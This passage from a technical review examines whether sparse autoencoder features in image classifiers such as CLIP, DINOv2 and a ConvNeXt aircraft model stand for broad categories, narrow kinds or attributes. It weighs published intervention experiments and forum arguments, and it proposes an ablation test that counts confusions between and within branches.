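Stevens and colleagues carried out the best-known interventions on SAE features in a vision model. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on 100 million patch vectors from layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. To get class scores, they trained a linear classifier on CLIP's class token to recognise 200 bird species, which it did with 79.9% accuracy.

To change a feature, they encode a patch vector x, alter one activation from z_i to z′_i and decode the result. They then add back the part of x that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

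x′ = x + (z′_i − z_i) d_i

The intervention therefore moves the vector along a single direction, and the SAE's reconstruction error cannot be responsible for the change in the output. Stevens and colleagues give four examples:

| Bird in the photograph | Feature they suppressed | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird |
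| Canada warbler | Black necklace on the chest | Wilson's warbler |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow |

Each new species resembles the original apart from the missing trait. For example, the gray kingbird has a grey chest where the tropical kingbird has a yellow one. This is good evidence that CLIP's vectors encode feather colour in a form a classifier can use.

This is much weaker evidence about categories. All four predictions were still birds, but the classifier could only name bird species. In the first three examples, the new species belongs to the same biological family as the old one, as we would expect if broader evidence for the family had survived. In the fourth, the prediction changed from a finch to a sparrow, which belongs to another family but has similar wing bars and no red. This fits the attribute account slightly better, because the new prediction matched the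 bird's remaining traits rather than its family. Four photographs are too few to decide between the accounts, and Stevens and colleagues don't report how often predictions changed overall or compare the results with those for other features.

Their second set of experiments used a classifier that could choose categories outside the branch. They trained a linear layer on DINOv2's patch vectors to label each patch with one of 151 categories, such as sand, bed or car, and then suppressed a feature on every patch of the picture. Without the sand feature, the classifier relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", while labels elsewhere hardly changed. Without the bed feature, it labeled the bedspread as a table. In both cases, the new labels were partly similar in kind to the old ones and partly just plausible at that spot in the scene, as water is next to a beach.

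In another picture, suppressing a car feature removed all the cars and also a van. The feature may therefore represent something broader than cars, such as road vehicles. This is the closest published example to removing a parent feature, but it is only one picture. Stevens and colleagues didn't compare the effect on cars and vans with the effect on features specific to either one.

### Steering whole images

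Two other studies change features in vision systems, but neither separates broad features from narrow ones. In one, Olson and colleagues amplified features inside Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, and could make the pictures more "elderly" or more like anime. They changed the part of the program that processes the text, so the results don't show how a classifier groups photographs.

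In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the class token of CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with class names. Multiplying all of an image's active features by the same factor raised CLIP's accuracy on nine datasets by up to 4.12 percentage points.

The gain doesn't show that CLIP depends on the features' meanings. Chatzoudis and colleagues prove that, apart from reconstruction error, the method turns x into x + α(x − b). Here α sets the size of the change, and b is the SAE's constant, which is close to the average vector. The score of class j, s_j = v_j · x, becomes

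(1 + α)s_j − α(v_j · b)

up to a common scale. The first term leaves the order of the classes as it was. Any improvement must come from the reconstruction error or from the second term, which lowers the classes that CLIP favours even on an average image. Neither requires a feature for dogs or for corgis.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also warn that the features that matter most for reconstruction aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for the answer. This is reasonable, because an SAE is trained only to rebuild the vector, and a large component that adds equally to every class score has no effect on the answer. Their experimental evidence is weaker. A version of their method that used similar images to choose which features to amplify raised accuracy by up to 21.44 points when it had those images' true labels. But a comparison method that steered CLIP's vectors with the same labels, apparently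 without an SAE, gained 20.16 points in the same test, so most of the improvement probably came from the labelled images.

### Landing gear, windows and biplane struts

Features within one category can show whether a classifier's fine distinctions depend on kinds or on parts. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt classifier to tell apart 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737 and the Dash 8, and it classified 92.2% of the test images correctly. Sharma then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 8,192 features on the network's last stage, which divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid.

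The features look like aircraft parts, and many are specific to a particular kind of aircraft. All 50 patches that most strongly activated one landing-gear feature came from Boeing 737s. Another feature responded to landing-gear struts and nearby areas on a single family, the Dash 8. Two features responded to cabin windows, one on business jets and one on airliners, although the training labels contained no such groups. Gulfstreams supplied 90% of the top patches for the business-jet feature, and 737s supplied 78% for the airliner feature, so it's uncertain how far either extends to other aircraft of its type. Sharma studied eight features closely, and none corresponded neatly to one part. The landing-gear features, for example, sometimes fired on engines.

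This mixture doesn't fit neatly into a tree of kinds or a list of parts. A network that combined general parts would have one landing-gear feature for all aircraft, while a network that refined categories might have a general 737 feature. An SAE could also produce "landing gear of a 737" by merging those two features, as it might merge "blue" and "square".

Sharma tested each of the eight features on the 50 test patches that activated it most. One test blurred the picture where the feature fired, and the other set the feature to zero inside the network.

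| Change | Average drop in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 region around the strongest patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Set the feature to zero at every position | 0.098 | 0% |

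Blurring a 3 × 3 region lowered the score 46 times as much as removing the feature from the whole picture, but a blur changes every feature in the region. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over several features and positions. The effect at a single position is weak partly because the network averages all 49 positions before it computes the scores.

The results also depend on how many features are active at a position, which Sharma doesn't report. If there are hundreds, each would hold only a small share of the evidence, and removing one would do little in any of the three accounts. Removing random features barely changed the score, but a random SAE feature is usually inactive on a given picture, so setting it to zero changes nothing. A fairer comparison would remove other features that were equally active on the same picture.

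### Connections inside InceptionV1

Bozoukov examined how features in one layer affect the next, where a coarse-to-fine process would have to be visible. But the chain described earlier, from animal features to features for dogs' fur and legs, is weak evidence of such a process.

Each link comes from removing a whole activation vector, which deletes everything the network had computed at that position, including any separate evidence for fur, legs or breed. Any of this could have caused the change in the next layer. Bozoukov also measures the effect only on the next layer's features, not on the class scores. The chain therefore shows which features respond to the same places in the picture, but not whether the animal feature helps the network recognise a dog.

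The finding that animal features concentrate in the 5 × 5 branch could lead to a better test, but it needs checking. Bozoukov reports that neurons in this branch account for about 40% of the general animal feature's "total norm". The branch supplies 64 of the layer's 512 channels, or one eighth. If the 40% is a share of the feature direction's squared length, it is more than three times what a random direction would have. If it is a share of the length, a random direction would have about 35%, because the square root of one eighth is about 0.35.

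If the concentration is real, researchers could switch off the 5 × 5 branch and compare how much worse the classifier becomes at recognizing animals and objects. They could switch off another branch of similar size as a control. A larger decline for animals would show that the classifier uses the branch for animals in general. To learn whether it uses a single animal feature, they would still have to remove that feature alone.

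### Giraffes, or fur and tail length?

Lucius Bushnaq states the attribute account most clearly, in a comment on the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). He imagines a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE trained on the second half might return features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". But no computation in that half uses a giraffe feature. Given the right fifty numbers, it could draw a unicorn, even if the training pictures contained none.

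The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would do this. Suppose an animal has all fifty attributes at strength 1, each with its own perpendicular direction of length 1. Representing the animal with one feature per attribute takes fifty active features and gives an L1 penalty of 50. A single feature that points along the sum of those directions gives a penalty of √50, or about 7.1. The dictionary needs one such feature for each kind of animal, but it may have room for thousands.

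A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that an SAE may not have room in its dictionary for a thousand animal features. A language model does a vast number of different things, and only about one at a time. If drawing animals were one task among many, an SAE might well learn fifty attribute features instead, because the dictionary must also hold features for the other tasks. However, nostalgebraist agreed that with one task and a large dictionary, the SAE would go wrong in the way Bushnaq describes.

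An ImageNet classifier is closer to that second case. It has one task and 1,000 classes, and the dictionaries that Olson and colleagues trained had about twelve features per class. The reply is more convincing for CLIP, which was trained on captions about almost anything.

In the same thread, Sam Marks proposed training an SAE on a network with random weights, and reported much the same result on a small language model as Bricken and colleagues had found with shuffled weights. This check doesn't answer Bushnaq's objection, because the network that draws animals has learned its fifty numbers, so an SAE would presumably find giraffes in the trained network and not in the random one.

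The published image features suggest that the problem occurs in some cases but not all. SAEs found attributes or parts such as blue feathers and landing gear without help. Both came from vectors for small patches of the image, where a wing can appear without the rest of the bird. The features for whales and warships came from DINOv2's summary of the whole image. SAEs may therefore find attributes and parts in patches and kinds of thing in whole images, but nobody seems to have compared the two in one network to check this.

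A network could also use both descriptions. One later step might use the combination of attributes that marks an elephant, while another uses only size. In a forum discussion of such a case, Newgas argued that if the attributes fully make up the elephant, the network does not represent "elephant" as a fundamental concept. Any step that needed to identify an elephant would have to check again for grey, big and mammal.

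For a classifier, this distinction matters more for broad categories than for narrow ones. The last layer has separate weights for each class, so even a network that represents only attributes has to combine them into a corgi score. It doesn't have to combine them into a dog score, because "dog" isn't one of ImageNet's classes. The objection is therefore fairly weak against corgi features, but claims about broader features such as "dog" need more evidence.

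### The missing test

None of these studies removed a parent feature from an image classifier and then counted the confusions between and within branches, and no such test seems to have appeared elsewhere. That experiment would best distinguish between the three accounts.

*HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, comes closest to comparing a parent feature with its children. It measures the margin by which the correct parent category outscores its rivals. Adding the parent's direction raised this margin by a median of 0.0523, and reversing the direction lowered it by 0.0474. But adding a child's direction raised it by the same amount as adding the parent's, and removing the parent lowered it by only 0.0086. *HiPACE* concludes that the effect belongs to a region shared by the whole family of features rather than to one parent feature.

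Absorption should produce a similar result. In the earlier calculation, adding the dog feature that had absorbed the animal direction would raise the animal score by about 71% as much as adding a pure animal feature. The equal effects in *HiPACE* suggest even more overlap. Absorption could also explain why removing the parent had so little effect, since the children would still carry most of what the parent represents. *HiPACE* recommends repeating the test after making the parent and child directions perpendicular.

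In an image classifier, the full test could go as follows:

1. Choose a layer well before the last one, find a dog feature there, and train a linear probe for "dog" to check that the feature's direction matches it.
2. Remove the feature from photographs that show a single dog, keeping the part of each vector that the SAE didn't reconstruct.
3. Record how often the highest-scoring class isn't a dog, and how often the highest-scoring dog class is the wrong breed.
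4. Repeat this for a breed feature, for both features together, and for unrelated features that are equally active on the same photographs.

The second count in step 3 uses only the scores for the dog classes, even when a truck class has the highest score overall. Otherwise, mistakes between breeds could seem to become rarer simply because the classifier mistook more dogs for trucks.

Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 photographs of dogs. It mistakes 20 for something other than a dog, and in 150 it scores the wrong breed highest among the dog breeds. Removing the dog feature might raise the number mistaken for something else to 120. In a parallel network whose dog feature adds equally to the scores of all breeds, the number of breed errors would stay at exactly 150. If it rose to 500, the breed decision must depend on the dog feature, either because later layers use the feature as a condition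 or because it also contains information about breeds. Removing the dog and breed features together would help to distinguish these two explanations.

If neither number changed, the dog feature might be unimportant, or narrower features might hold enough evidence for "dog" to make up for its loss. Researchers could then use the probe to remove the dog component from the whole activation vector, whichever features carry it. If this caused a large rise in confusions when removing the dog feature alone had not, it would mean that the classifier uses the broad category and that the dictionary has failed to isolate it.
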